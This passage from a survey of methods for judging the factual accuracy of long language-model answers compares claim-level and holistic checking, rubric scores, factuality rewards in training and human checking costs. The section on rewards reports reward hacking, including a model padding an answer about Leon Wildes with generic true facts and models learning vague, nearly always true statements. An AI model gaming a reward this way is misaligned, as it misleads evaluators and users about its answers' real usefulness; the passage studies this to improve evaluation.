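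Fixed rules then turn the description into about 15 simple checks per question. If seven dishes would be acceptable and the list is Answer-Critical, one Answer-Critical check asks whether the answer mentions at least two of them, and seven Valuable checks ask about each dish. A process gets one check for each step and another for the order. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for each level of importance is

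(met + 0.5 × partially met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partially met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

Suppose an answer meets five of six Answer-Critical checks. If it omits the sixth, it scores 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. If it gets the sixth wrong, it scores 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The final score weights the three levels at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so an error about something vital lowers the score much more than an error about background, a distinction plain precision can't make.

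Here are four of the 14 models tested:

| Model | GAMUT score | Checks met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 29.7% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.4% | 39.8% | 8.7% |

GPT-4o contradicted fewer checks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a measure that counted only errors could easily rank it higher. But GPT-4o also missed more than half of what its answers should have contained. Part of the problem was that the models didn't always recognize the objects. When the question named the object, GPT-4o's score rose to 56.5% and Gemini's to 73.7%, but both models still left out a lot.

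The choice of penalty for contradictions affects the ranking. Qwen met many more checks than GPT-4o but finished just behind it. If contradictions were penalized no more than omissions, Qwen would lead by about nine points, based on the percentages in the table and ignoring importance levels.

The ranking barely depends on which model judges the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, and neither favoured its own answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, also drafted the questions and the descriptions of good answers. It may have an advantage if its drafts contain the facts it tends to mention, and a second judge using the same checks wouldn't reveal that.

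It's also unclear how much the added structure contributes. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues report that 98% of questions need more than a list of isolated facts, but that figure counts descriptions they designed to have such structure. They also don't compare the final scores with those from a plain list. The checks can't replace precision either, because they don't penalize a false claim on a matter that no check covers. And the method works only for questions that somebody has prepared, so it can't grade answers to whatever a user asks.

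### Claim verdicts as rewards

When a score becomes a reward in training, a model can learn to exploit whatever the score leaves out. If the reward is precision, the simplest way to do this is to say less, because it's much easier to get one fact right than fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

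People can supply a more informative reward by marking the exact words that are wrong. Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Because completeness has its own reward, an answer that leaves things out receives a lower reward. But people have to find the errors first, and the experiments on whole answers suggest that they miss many.

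Automatic claim-level checking can replace people in scoring answers for training. In an approach that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues associate with Tian and colleagues (2023), a model writes several answers to each question, an automatic checker scores them, and the model trains on pairs of a more and a less factual answer. The more factual answer tends to be shorter, so the model can learn to prefer short answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%.

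Reinforcement learning goes further, with the model writing new answers throughout training and getting a reward for each one. Speed was an obstacle, because VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer. The team cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They then had to stop the model from finding ways around the reward. In an early experiment, it answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes by saying that it had few details about his work, followed by a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

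reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and λ and μ set the weights. The first part is roughly precision. The second rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. With natural logarithms, going from 10 supported claims to 11 adds 0.087 to the logarithm, and going from 40 to 41 adds 0.024. For the third part, a language model compares the whole answer with one from a reference model, which should catch the answer about immigration law. On six test sets, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 points, while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. So training on claim verdicts doesn't have to make answers shorter, but this version also needed a judgement of the whole answer.

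Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checked each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. They gave a language model the answer and some retrieved web documents, and asked it to look for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. This avoids the 40 separate checks that would make a true answer fail. It also removes the benefit of padding, because a trivial truth can't raise the reward of an answer that contains an error.

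An all-or-nothing reward has its own problems. The training method compares several answers to the same question, so if every answer contains an error, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. False claims also go unpenalized if the documents don't mention the subject. And a short, vague answer is still the safest way to avoid contradictions. The researchers discourage such answers with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In one test, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers when the penalty was too weak, and tripling it solved the problem.

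They compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *Only Say What You Know* later repeated two of them. Its F1 scores, averaged over five sets of questions that include one from the earlier study, are in the last column here:

| Further training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Overall quality (AlpacaEval) | F1 in the later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 65.6 |
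| Pairs chosen by claim-level score | 53.4% | 53.0 | – |
| Reward: LLM judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | – |
| Reward: share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 | 65.2 |
| Reward: all or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 65.8 |

Rewarding overall quality made the answers less factual, which fits the evidence that raters reward confident writing. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Both factual rewards worked much better. The all-or-nothing reward led to slightly more accurate answers than the claim-level reward. The gap was wider on a smaller model from the same family, where 37.7% of claims were unsupported with the all-or-nothing reward and 46.9% with the claim-level one. The two rewards differed more in overall quality. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers, the claim-level reward lowered the result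 by more than 12 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with it had learned to write general statements that are nearly always true. This is the same padding problem as in *Core*, although here nobody had asked the model to pad its answers.

The all-or-nothing reward also made answers shorter, mostly by removing wrong claims. Biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to decline questions. It declined 55% of short questions about little-known subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

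This makes the F1 results look disappointing, because neither reward improved on the original model by more than a fraction of a point. The two studies used mostly different questions and measures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. F1 also depends on the number of supported claims, so a model that becomes more cautious can gain precision but lose F1 by making fewer of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, both rewards raised F1 from 61.5 to about 68.

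*Only Say What You Know* uses claim verdicts to label the model's reasoning instead of rewarding its answers. VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer so that it relies only on those steps. By training on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, the model learns to mark its own doubtful steps and leave them out of its answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's F1 to 69.1, and a second stage of training, guided by a stronger model, raised it to 70.6. The comparison with rival methods isn't independent, because the researchers ran those methods themselves and VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final score.

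Rewriting can introduce errors too. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a similar process, in which a language model merges separate claims back into a biography. The two sets of biographies produced this way would have scored 100% if every step had worked perfectly, but they scored 94.4% and 92.7%. The researchers examined 20 biographies with errors and found that merging had introduced the error in five. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the checker wrongly rejecting true claims, since a checker that passes 95% of true claims would give a flawless biography a score of about 95%.

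## The same texts judged both ways

Few studies have applied both holistic rating and claim-level checking to the same texts, which a fair comparison requires. In the main experiment with human raters, scores became much more consistent when raters judged one clause at a time, but nobody tested whether they also found more errors. When language models are the judges, results depend on the kind of error. Splitting an answer into claims works well for catching contradictions but poorly for catching omissions, and a good checker often does better on short texts without splitting them.

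### Long summaries rated by people

Krishna and colleagues used 120 summaries of a little over 200 words each. Some summarized science fiction stories and others biomedical papers, and the writers were people and language models of the time. Three raters scored each summary as a whole for how faithful it was to its source. Three raters also gave every clause a yes or a no, and the share of yeses became the summary's score. The table shows how far apart the three scores for a summary typically were, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

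| Summaries of | Rated as a whole | Rated clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. For the stories, both ranked human-written summaries first and the same model last. This is reassuring, but each comparison had only three systems, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

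A smaller spread makes a study more informative for the same number of summaries. Researchers often test automatic measures by how well they correlate with human scores. On the biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in that correlation fell from 0.35 with whole-summary scores to 0.15 with clause scores.

Splitting may not explain all of the reduction in spread. One rater's 70 out of 100 can mean the same as another's 85, whereas a yes-or-no judgment leaves less room for personal habits. The biomedical raters used a five-point scale for whole summaries, so a one-point disagreement became a gap of at least 20 on the 100-point scale. Some of the spread in the whole-summary scores probably came from how raters used the scale, even where they agreed about the facts.

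The two methods also had different raters. For the stories, the researchers reused whole-summary scores from an earlier study. For the biomedical papers, they hired three new people to score whole summaries, because judging clauses might have changed how the first group read. Two of the three had PhDs in biomedical fields, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why their scores varied more. The clause raters saw highlights on source passages that might be relevant, which could have led them to agree more often. That effect was probably small, since highlighting didn't improve agreement in a separate test.

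### Consistent scores can still miss errors

A small spread doesn't show that raters found the errors. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, five of them false, and each rater independently misses each false clause half of the time. The correct score is 80%, but raters will give 90% on average. The standard deviation of their scores will be

√(5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 25 ≈ 4.5 points

This is smaller than any spread in the table, even though the raters miss half the errors. Averaging over many clauses hides that each rater misses different errors. Verdicts on single clauses give a better idea of how much the raters disagreed. All three agreed on 82% of clauses about the stories and 74% of those about the biomedical papers.

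To measure raters' accuracy, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses from human-written summaries by swapping a name or adding a negation. They then adjusted the rest of each summary so that it didn't reveal the change. Raters checked these clauses and 50 intact ones against the story, and 93% of their verdicts were correct. Even if every wrong verdict was on a false clause, raters missed only about 14% of the false clauses.

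That looks far better than the 27% of planted flaws that OpenAI's labelers found when reading whole summaries, but the tests differed in more than method. The people who planted OpenAI's flaws were trying to hide them, while a swapped name is a crude error. Krishna and colleagues' raters knew which clause to examine and had passed a test on the same kinds of error to get the job. Their study also had no second group of raters looking for the same planted errors in whole summaries, which a fair comparison would have needed.

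The raters' skill mattered, because splitting a text doesn't make an untrained or hurried rater accurate. When the researchers gave the qualification test to crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, only 62% of their verdicts were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%.

Almost all the freelancers who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source before judging clauses, to follow the plot and work out who "he" or "she" was. Much of their accuracy may therefore come from reading the whole text, which automatic checkers can't do if they see only a few retrieved passages.

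### Marking errors and then giving a score

Raters can also do both, first marking the errors in a text and then giving it an overall score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) tested this on machine translations. The raters marked each error and how serious it was, but not its type. They agreed with one another more closely than raters using a protocol that requires experts to classify every error. The marks alone gave worse results than the marks and the overall score together.

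Marking errors probably makes raters pay attention to them before scoring, as the error checklist seemed to do in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Translation is an easier case, though, because the rater has the original text and doesn't need to search for evidence.

In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts marked errors in long answers and also chose the better answer overall. Of the factual errors they marked, 42% covered a phrase, 45% a sentence and 13% several sentences. A checker that sees only one short claim at a time could easily miss the errors that cover several sentences. The experts' reasons for preferring an answer included clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding, so their preferences couldn't replace the marked errors as a measure of accuracy.

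Some experts already split answers into claims mentally. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer to a legal question. The lawyers typically checked each assertion for accuracy, then for relevance, and looked for critical omissions. Formal splitting may change less for raters like these than for a crowdworker who skims. Enguehard and colleagues also report that lawyers agreed with one another more when software had split the answers for them, but this is again evidence that the ratings were more consistent, not that they were more accurate.

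### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Experiments with LLM judges can hold much more constant, because the same model can judge the same answer under different instructions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judge had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four prompts:

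- Split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Judge the answer as a whole, using a rubric that mentions correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Split both.

The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the other candidate was false. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need an answer for each possible meaning, and QAMPARI has questions with long lists of correct answers. For these two datasets, the other candidate contained only half of the correct answers, so it was incomplete but not necessarily false.

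These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| What the judge did | TruthfulQA | QAMPARI | ASQA | Incomplete ASQA answers labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.8% | 92.8% | 56.5% | 16% |
| Used the holistic rubric | 96.8% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 47% |
| Split the reference | 97.3% | 99.5% | 93.3% | 87% |
| Split both | 98.0% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 61% |

On ASQA, the holistic rubric beat splitting the answer by 7.25 to 15.5 points with each of four judges: GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite. Splitting the reference beat the rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points with the three judges tested with it. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was at least as good as the rubric for every judge. The advantage was statistically significant for Sonnet and Gemini, which each did better with splitting on 12 of the 200 questions and worse on none.

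The type of error explains most of this. Suppose the question is which Nobel Prizes Marie Curie won, and the reference lists Physics in 1903 and Chemistry in 1911. An answer that mentions only the Physics prize yields one claim, which the reference supports, so a judge that splits the answer finds nothing wrong. A judge that splits the reference gets two claims and finds that the answer lacks one of them. If the answer instead gives 1912 for the Chemistry prize, splitting the answer works well, because one of the resulting claims contains the wrong year.

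On ASQA, splitting both the answer and the reference into claims did better than the rubric but clearly worse than splitting the reference alone, although in theory it should combine these advantages. The extra list of the answer's claims seems to have made the judge more lenient about omissions.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the rubric mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer did not. Zhang tried a splitting prompt that asked for both accuracy and completeness on a sample of 50 ASQA answers. Opus was still right on only 78% of them, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric. Letting the judges write more didn't close the gap either.

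### Complete or merely correct

Zhang's results depend on counting incomplete answers as partly wrong, which many readers wouldn't do. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all from ASQA. One of the nine was about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The answer correctly gave the date of ratification, but the reference also covered the amendment's passage. The constructed label was "partially supported", while Zhang chose "supported".

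Changing those nine labels reversed the ranking:

| Correct out of 60 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Used the holistic rubric | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Split the reference | 50 | 51 | 52 |

The differences are tiny, and one person who knew the purpose of the experiment supplied all the labels. Still, the reversal shows that the large gaps on ASQA mostly reflect completeness, so they are not a reason to prefer the rubric for someone who only wants to know whether an answer contains a false statement.

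A reference also has to suit the answer. When Zhang had two models write their own answers to ASQA questions, the judge that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete. Some of the rejected answers probably were incomplete, but a good answer can also leave out something the reference happens to mention. The rubric agreed with the labels more often than splitting the answer did, but the labels were unreliable because Zhang made the "partial" answers by cutting text automatically, and a quarter of them differed from the full answer only by an extra full stop.

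This experiment also leaves out much of what makes claim-level checking difficult. The judge was given a reference, so it didn't have to search for evidence, and it did everything in one step, unlike FActScore. The false answers in TruthfulQA were short, well-known misconceptions, which every method detected roughly 90% of the time or more. A biography with one wrong date among 40 correct claims would be a harder test and might favour splitting more.

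### When splitting helps a fact-checking program

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested complete fact-checking programs that search for evidence. They gave each program the same texts unsplit and split in three ways, using the splitters from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The program scored each claim and combined the scores into one verdict for the text. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the program's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing gives 50%.

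| Text | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT's answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped AlignScore slightly with two of the three splitters, but it made MiniCheck, a much better checker of Wikipedia claims, worse every time. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. The results for the ChatGPT answers fit this pattern less well, because GPT-4o mini was the stronger checker there and still gained two points with VeriScore's splitter. With only 184 answers, a two-point difference could easily be chance.

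They also report a large improvement in MiniCheck's F1 on ChatGPT's answers, from 48 to about 68, but its balanced accuracy rose by about two points at most. This means the checker mainly started giving one of the two verdicts more often, without getting much better at telling supported answers from unsupported ones.

The researchers explain the mixed results as a trade-off between easier claims and additional mistakes:

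gain = A(single claims) × (1 − E) − A(whole text) × (1 − e)

A is the checker's accuracy on a text of that length when nothing else goes wrong, e is the chance of an error in one search for evidence, and E is the combined chance of an error from splitting and from searching several times. Suppose E is 20% and e is 5%. If a weak checker is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on single claims, splitting raises its final accuracy from 57% to 64%. If a strong checker is 85% accurate on whole texts and 92% accurate on single claims, splitting lowers its final accuracy from about 81% to 74%. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure E or e separately, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't predict where splitting starts to help.

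Longer texts should benefit more, because they leave more room for improvement. To test this, the researchers joined between one and nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. The table gives the F1 for four lengths:

| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | Best result | Split into nine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94, unsplit | 0.85 |
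| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88, with 3 claims | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86, with 3 or 4 claims | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73, with 6 claims | 0.62 |

(Only figures in the same row are comparable, because longer texts were more likely to contain an error.)

A little splitting helped all but the shortest texts, but the best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences. Most splitters produce far more claims than that. FActScore's method, for example, would turn five sentences of a typical ChatGPT biography into more than 20 claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also found that checkers such as Inst-LLAMA didn't perform best on the smallest claims.

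Hu and colleagues wanted one verdict per text, and the number of claims that looks best depends partly on how they combined the scores, so their results don't mean that long answers should be split into fewer claims than sentences. They used the harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to low scores, and passed a text if the result was above 0.5. If nine claims score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (9 ÷ 0.95 + 1 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51, and the text passes even though the checker clearly rejected one claim. Somebody reading the ten verdicts would have found the error, so splitting can be useful even when it makes the final verdict less accurate.

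*MiniCheck* (2024) used a stricter rule, counting a text as supported only if every claim in it was. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, so the harmonic mean alone doesn't explain the lack of a consistent benefit. But most of the texts were single sentences that split into two to four claims, so this test is also less relevant to long answers.

### Better claims and better evidence

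Bad splitting caused part of the harm. Hu and colleagues looked at cases where the program was right about the unsplit text but wrong after splitting, and found familiar splitting mistakes such as missing context and needless repetition. When they had GPT-4o check the list of claims for such mistakes and correct them, the balanced accuracy of GPT-4o mini with FActScore's splitter rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on ChatGPT's answers, slightly above the 65.3% it got without splitting.

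Whether splitting a claim helps also depends on the evidence the checker gets. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved accuracy only when each smaller claim came with evidence chosen for it. When the checker got the same evidence for every part, splitting didn't improve accuracy in two of the datasets, and it could make the results worse. This makes sense because a passage that supports a whole claim may cover only one of its parts in a form the checker can use.

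Newer work hasn't found that splitting short claims generally helps. In *The Warrant Gap*, small open models were less accurate on short claims when they had to fill fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. Splitting into atomic claims lowered accuracy less, keeping it close to what the models achieved when asked directly.

### Which method matches the experts

Two recent methods for judging legal answers did better by splitting the answers into parts, but both studies took the experts' scores as correct. Enguehard and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split answers about contracts into short statements, mark each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and add statements for anything important that was missing. The resulting relevance scores, which account for omissions, had a correlation with lawyers' 1-to-5 ratings of 0.37 on their own dataset and 0.35 on a public one. The ready-made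 LLM judges they tried got no higher than 0.08.

A correlation of 0.37 is still weak, and one of the ready-made judges also considers parts of an answer separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. On the public dataset, the ready-made judges matched the lawyers' exact rating more often, 41% to 45% of the time compared with 35%. Enguehard and colleagues attribute this to the judges giving nearly every answer a perfect score, which is often right if most answers are good but doesn't help find the bad ones.

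*Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of language models, describes a judge that splits up both the answer and an expert's reference answer. It checks facts from the answer against the reference, then checks whether the answer meets criteria drawn from the reference. Researchers compared the judge's scores with those of four legal experts. A language model's single overall rating had a correlation of only 0.35 with the experts' scores, and splitting both texts closed most of the gap between the judge and the experts. The final score weighted completeness more than precision, so the result fits Zhang's finding that judges need a list of what an answer should contain.

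If lawyers overlook a false statement, a judge that catches it will agree with them less and look worse. Enguehard and colleagues added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the public dataset, but the correlations above are for relevance and don't show how many of those errors each method found.

When the differences in accuracy are large, the choice of method may hardly matter. Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, tested what happens when a system that searches for information retrieves false text. An LLM judge rated whole answers to 110 questions, and a claim-level check covered 25 of the questions. These are the average scores for three of the systems, where 1 means full support:

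| System | Whole answer, accurate text | Whole answer, false text | Claims, accurate text | Claims, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything it retrieves | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Field-Selector, which can reject the text | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Soft-Conductor, which can also combine answers | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Either method would show that false text seriously harms the first system's performance. The two methods rank the other two systems differently overall, but the margins are about one point or less, and the claim-level check used fewer questions and gave no credit for uncertain claims. The whole-answer judge also made at least one clear mistake when it gave full marks to an answer about William Post that got biographical details wrong.

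### The comparisons side by side

The table includes the earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which misleading summaries contained true events in the wrong order.

| Study | Judge | Text | Error type | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | People | Long summaries | Unsupported statements | Claim-level for consistency; errors found not compared |
| *Error Span Annotation* | People | Machine translations | Translation errors | Marked errors plus an overall score |
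| Zhang, TruthfulQA | LLM judges | Short answers | Contradictions | Splitting the answer, slightly, or a tie |
| Zhang, ASQA | LLM judges | Answers covering several meanings | Omissions | Splitting the reference, then holistic |
| Zhang, QAMPARI | LLM judges | Lists of answers | Omissions | Holistic and splitting the reference, about equal |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Summaries of stories | True events in the wrong order | Holistic |
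| Hu and colleagues, Wikipedia | Fact-checking programs | Short claims | Unsupported statements | Unsplit with the strong checker; usually split with the weak one |
| Hu and colleagues, Bing Chat | Fact-checking program | One to nine sentences | False statements | Unsplit for one sentence; a few claims for longer texts |
| *MiniCheck* | GPT-4 and small checkers | Mostly short claims | Unsupported statements | No consistent winner |
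| Enguehard and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answers about contracts | Irrelevance and omissions | Claim-level, by correlation with lawyers |
| *Thomson* | LLM judge | Legal answers | Errors and omissions | Splitting both sides, by correlation with experts |
| Eletter and colleagues | LLM judge | Answers of several sentences | Errors from false retrieved text | Same main result |

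## What each method costs

If the rater has already read the source, checking a 200-word summary clause by clause costs roughly ten times as much as giving it one overall score. If the rater has to read a long source for a single summary, reading makes up most of the cost, and checking clause by clause costs only about 50% more. Software can check a simple answer claim by claim for a cent or two in search fees plus the cost of running a model, but a careful automatic check of a long research report can cost over $200.

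### Checking each claim by hand

For human checkers, a simple model covers most of the cost:

cost per answer = claims × hours per claim × hourly pay × raters per claim

Three studies give enough figures to fill it in:

| | Min and colleagues, biographies | Krishna and colleagues, summaries | Huang and colleagues, research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 34 | about 25 | 200 (assumed) |
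| Time per claim | 17–28 seconds (implied) | 41 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $15–25 | $15–16.50 | about $30 |
| Raters per claim | usually 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cost per answer | $4 | $13–14 | about $2,540 |

Min and colleagues report the $4 figure directly. It works out at about 12 cents a claim, which buys less than half a minute of a freelancer's time. Checkers can settle most claims about a person from one Wikipedia page, and each task contained three biographies of the same person, which saved time. But at that speed a checker can't look far beyond the person's own page, and the checkers' known mistakes came from not looking further.

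Checking by hand the 6,500 biographies that the researchers scored automatically would have cost $26,000 at $4 each. The actual cost per biography would vary widely, because GPT-4 wrote about 61 claims per biography and the Alpaca models about 17. Leaving out refusals, the biographies contain roughly 196,000 claims, which would cost about $23,000 to check at 12 cents each, close to the original estimate.

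The 41 seconds is a median from the experiment in which Krishna and colleagues planted errors in summaries of stories. For the first five clauses of a summary, the median was 116 seconds because raters were still learning the story. If five clauses take 116 seconds each and the other 20 take 41 each, one rater needs 23 minutes instead of 17, and three raters cost $18 to $19. Highlighting the right passages in the story cut the time for early clauses to 60 seconds but barely changed the overall median. Automatic highlights, which were sometimes wrong, raised the overall median to 48 seconds.

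Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert-hours to label 944 claims from research reports, or about 25 minutes and $12.70 a claim. These figures include the experts' initial labelling, which they did by themselves, and three more rounds in which they reconsidered claims where an automatic checker disagreed with them. On the main test set, the initial labelling took 65.5% of their time. If that share holds for all 944 claims, a first verdict took about 17 minutes. Reconsidering a claim took a little over half as long as the first verdict in the next round and less than a third as long in the last two.

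None of these figures includes the cost of recruitment. Min and colleagues gave every worker a two-hour qualification test, and Krishna and colleagues paid nine freelancers to take a test that only six passed. These costs matter little in a large study, but they could easily exceed the cost of checking a dozen answers.

### Giving one overall score

Few studies have measured how long it takes to judge the accuracy of a whole answer. The best match is in *SQuALITY*, where Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) collected the whole-summary scores that Krishna and colleagues later compared with their clause scores. A rater got $8 to score 15 summaries of one story from 1 to 100 for correctness, coverage and overall quality, and another $8 if they hadn't read the story before. That comes to 53 cents per summary, or $1.07 with the reading.

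Wang and colleagues don't report how long the scoring took. They also paid writers $8 to review 15 summaries by other writers, which took 20 to 30 minutes, or 80 to 120 seconds per summary. The reviewers had already read the story, and they marked factual errors and wrote feedback as well as ranking the summaries.

Other whole-text judgements take a little longer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. Individual annotators' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. Stories contain no facts to look up, so these times mostly reflect reading and deciding. In *LFQA-E* (2024), comparing two long answers took about seven minutes, but the annotators first picked out the key information from a reference answer, which is a step towards claim-level checking.

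Raters may spend little of this time on accuracy. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters scored answers faster for accuracy than for completeness, specificity or the handling of uncertainty. This could mean that accuracy was easy to judge, or that few raters looked anything up.

In these studies, an overall score takes about 1.5 to 3.5 minutes, which costs about 35 to 90 cents at $15 an hour. Marking errors directly in the text, without listing claims, seems to cost about the same. Crowdworkers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) took 129 seconds per text and cost about $500 for 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini did the same job for $3.60. Small differences in time mean little because the texts in these studies differ in length and difficulty.

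For story summaries, the time spent reading the story makes a big difference to the cost comparison. The clause-by-clause figures below are based on $15 an hour and 17 to 23 minutes of checking. I assume that the checking time excludes reading the full story, which Wang and colleagues estimate takes 20 to 40 minutes.

| One rater, one summary | Overall score | Clause by clause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
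| Story already read | $0.53 | $4.30–5.90 | 8 to 11 |
| Story read once for 15 summaries | $1.07 | $4.80–6.40 | 4.5 to 6 |
| Story read for this summary only | $8.53 | $12.30–13.90 | about 1.5 |

Someone who has paid a rater to read a whole story and judge one summary should probably pay a bit more for a verdict on each clause. An overall score is cheap only when the rater already knows the source or skips reading it, and a rater who skips it can't catch many errors.

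### Checking only some of the claims

The simplest way to save money is to check a random sample of claims. Krishna and colleagues tested this by going back to their full set of verdicts and keeping only some of them. They measured how well the partial scores preserved the order of the summaries, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

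When scores used only half of the clauses, Kendall's tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so about 89% to 95% of pairs stayed in the same order (ignoring ties). The spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, scores for biomedical papers varied more than whole-summary scores did, so splitting lost its main benefit.

The result for half the clauses is slightly too favorable. Each partial score reuses verdicts from the full score it is compared with, which raises the correlation. Each of the three raters also got a different random half, so together they covered about 88% of the clauses (1 − 0.5³). A study with one rater per summary would cover only 50%. Checking half the clauses also saves less than half the time, because raters still have to check the early clauses, which are slow. Checking 12 clauses instead of 25 would take about 14 minutes instead of 23, plus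 the same reading time in either case.

Sampling works much less well when errors are rare. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, two of them false, and a checker looks at a random 50. The chance that the sample contains neither false claim is

(50 ÷ 100) × (49 ÷ 99) ≈ 25%

The answer therefore gets a perfect score in a quarter of cases, and the check finds both errors in only another quarter. If 20 claims were false, the chance of missing all of them would be less than one in a million. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may not suit summaries with very few errors, but say that systems then made many. That was a reasonable defence in 2023, but it gets weaker as models make fewer errors.

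Sampling claims is still a good way to estimate a model's average accuracy, but a poor way to decide whether a single answer is safe to use. Over many answers, the overestimates and underestimates tend to balance, and a researcher with a fixed budget may learn more by checking half the claims in twice as many answers.

For a single answer, checking the riskiest claims first makes more sense than checking a random sample. Huang and colleagues had experts label about 40 claims per report, chosen for their importance and their risk of being wrong. At 25 minutes per claim, that takes about 17 hours, while a full set of 200 would take about 85. If ten of the 200 claims are false, a random 40 will include two of them on average, while a selection in which errors are three times as common will include six.

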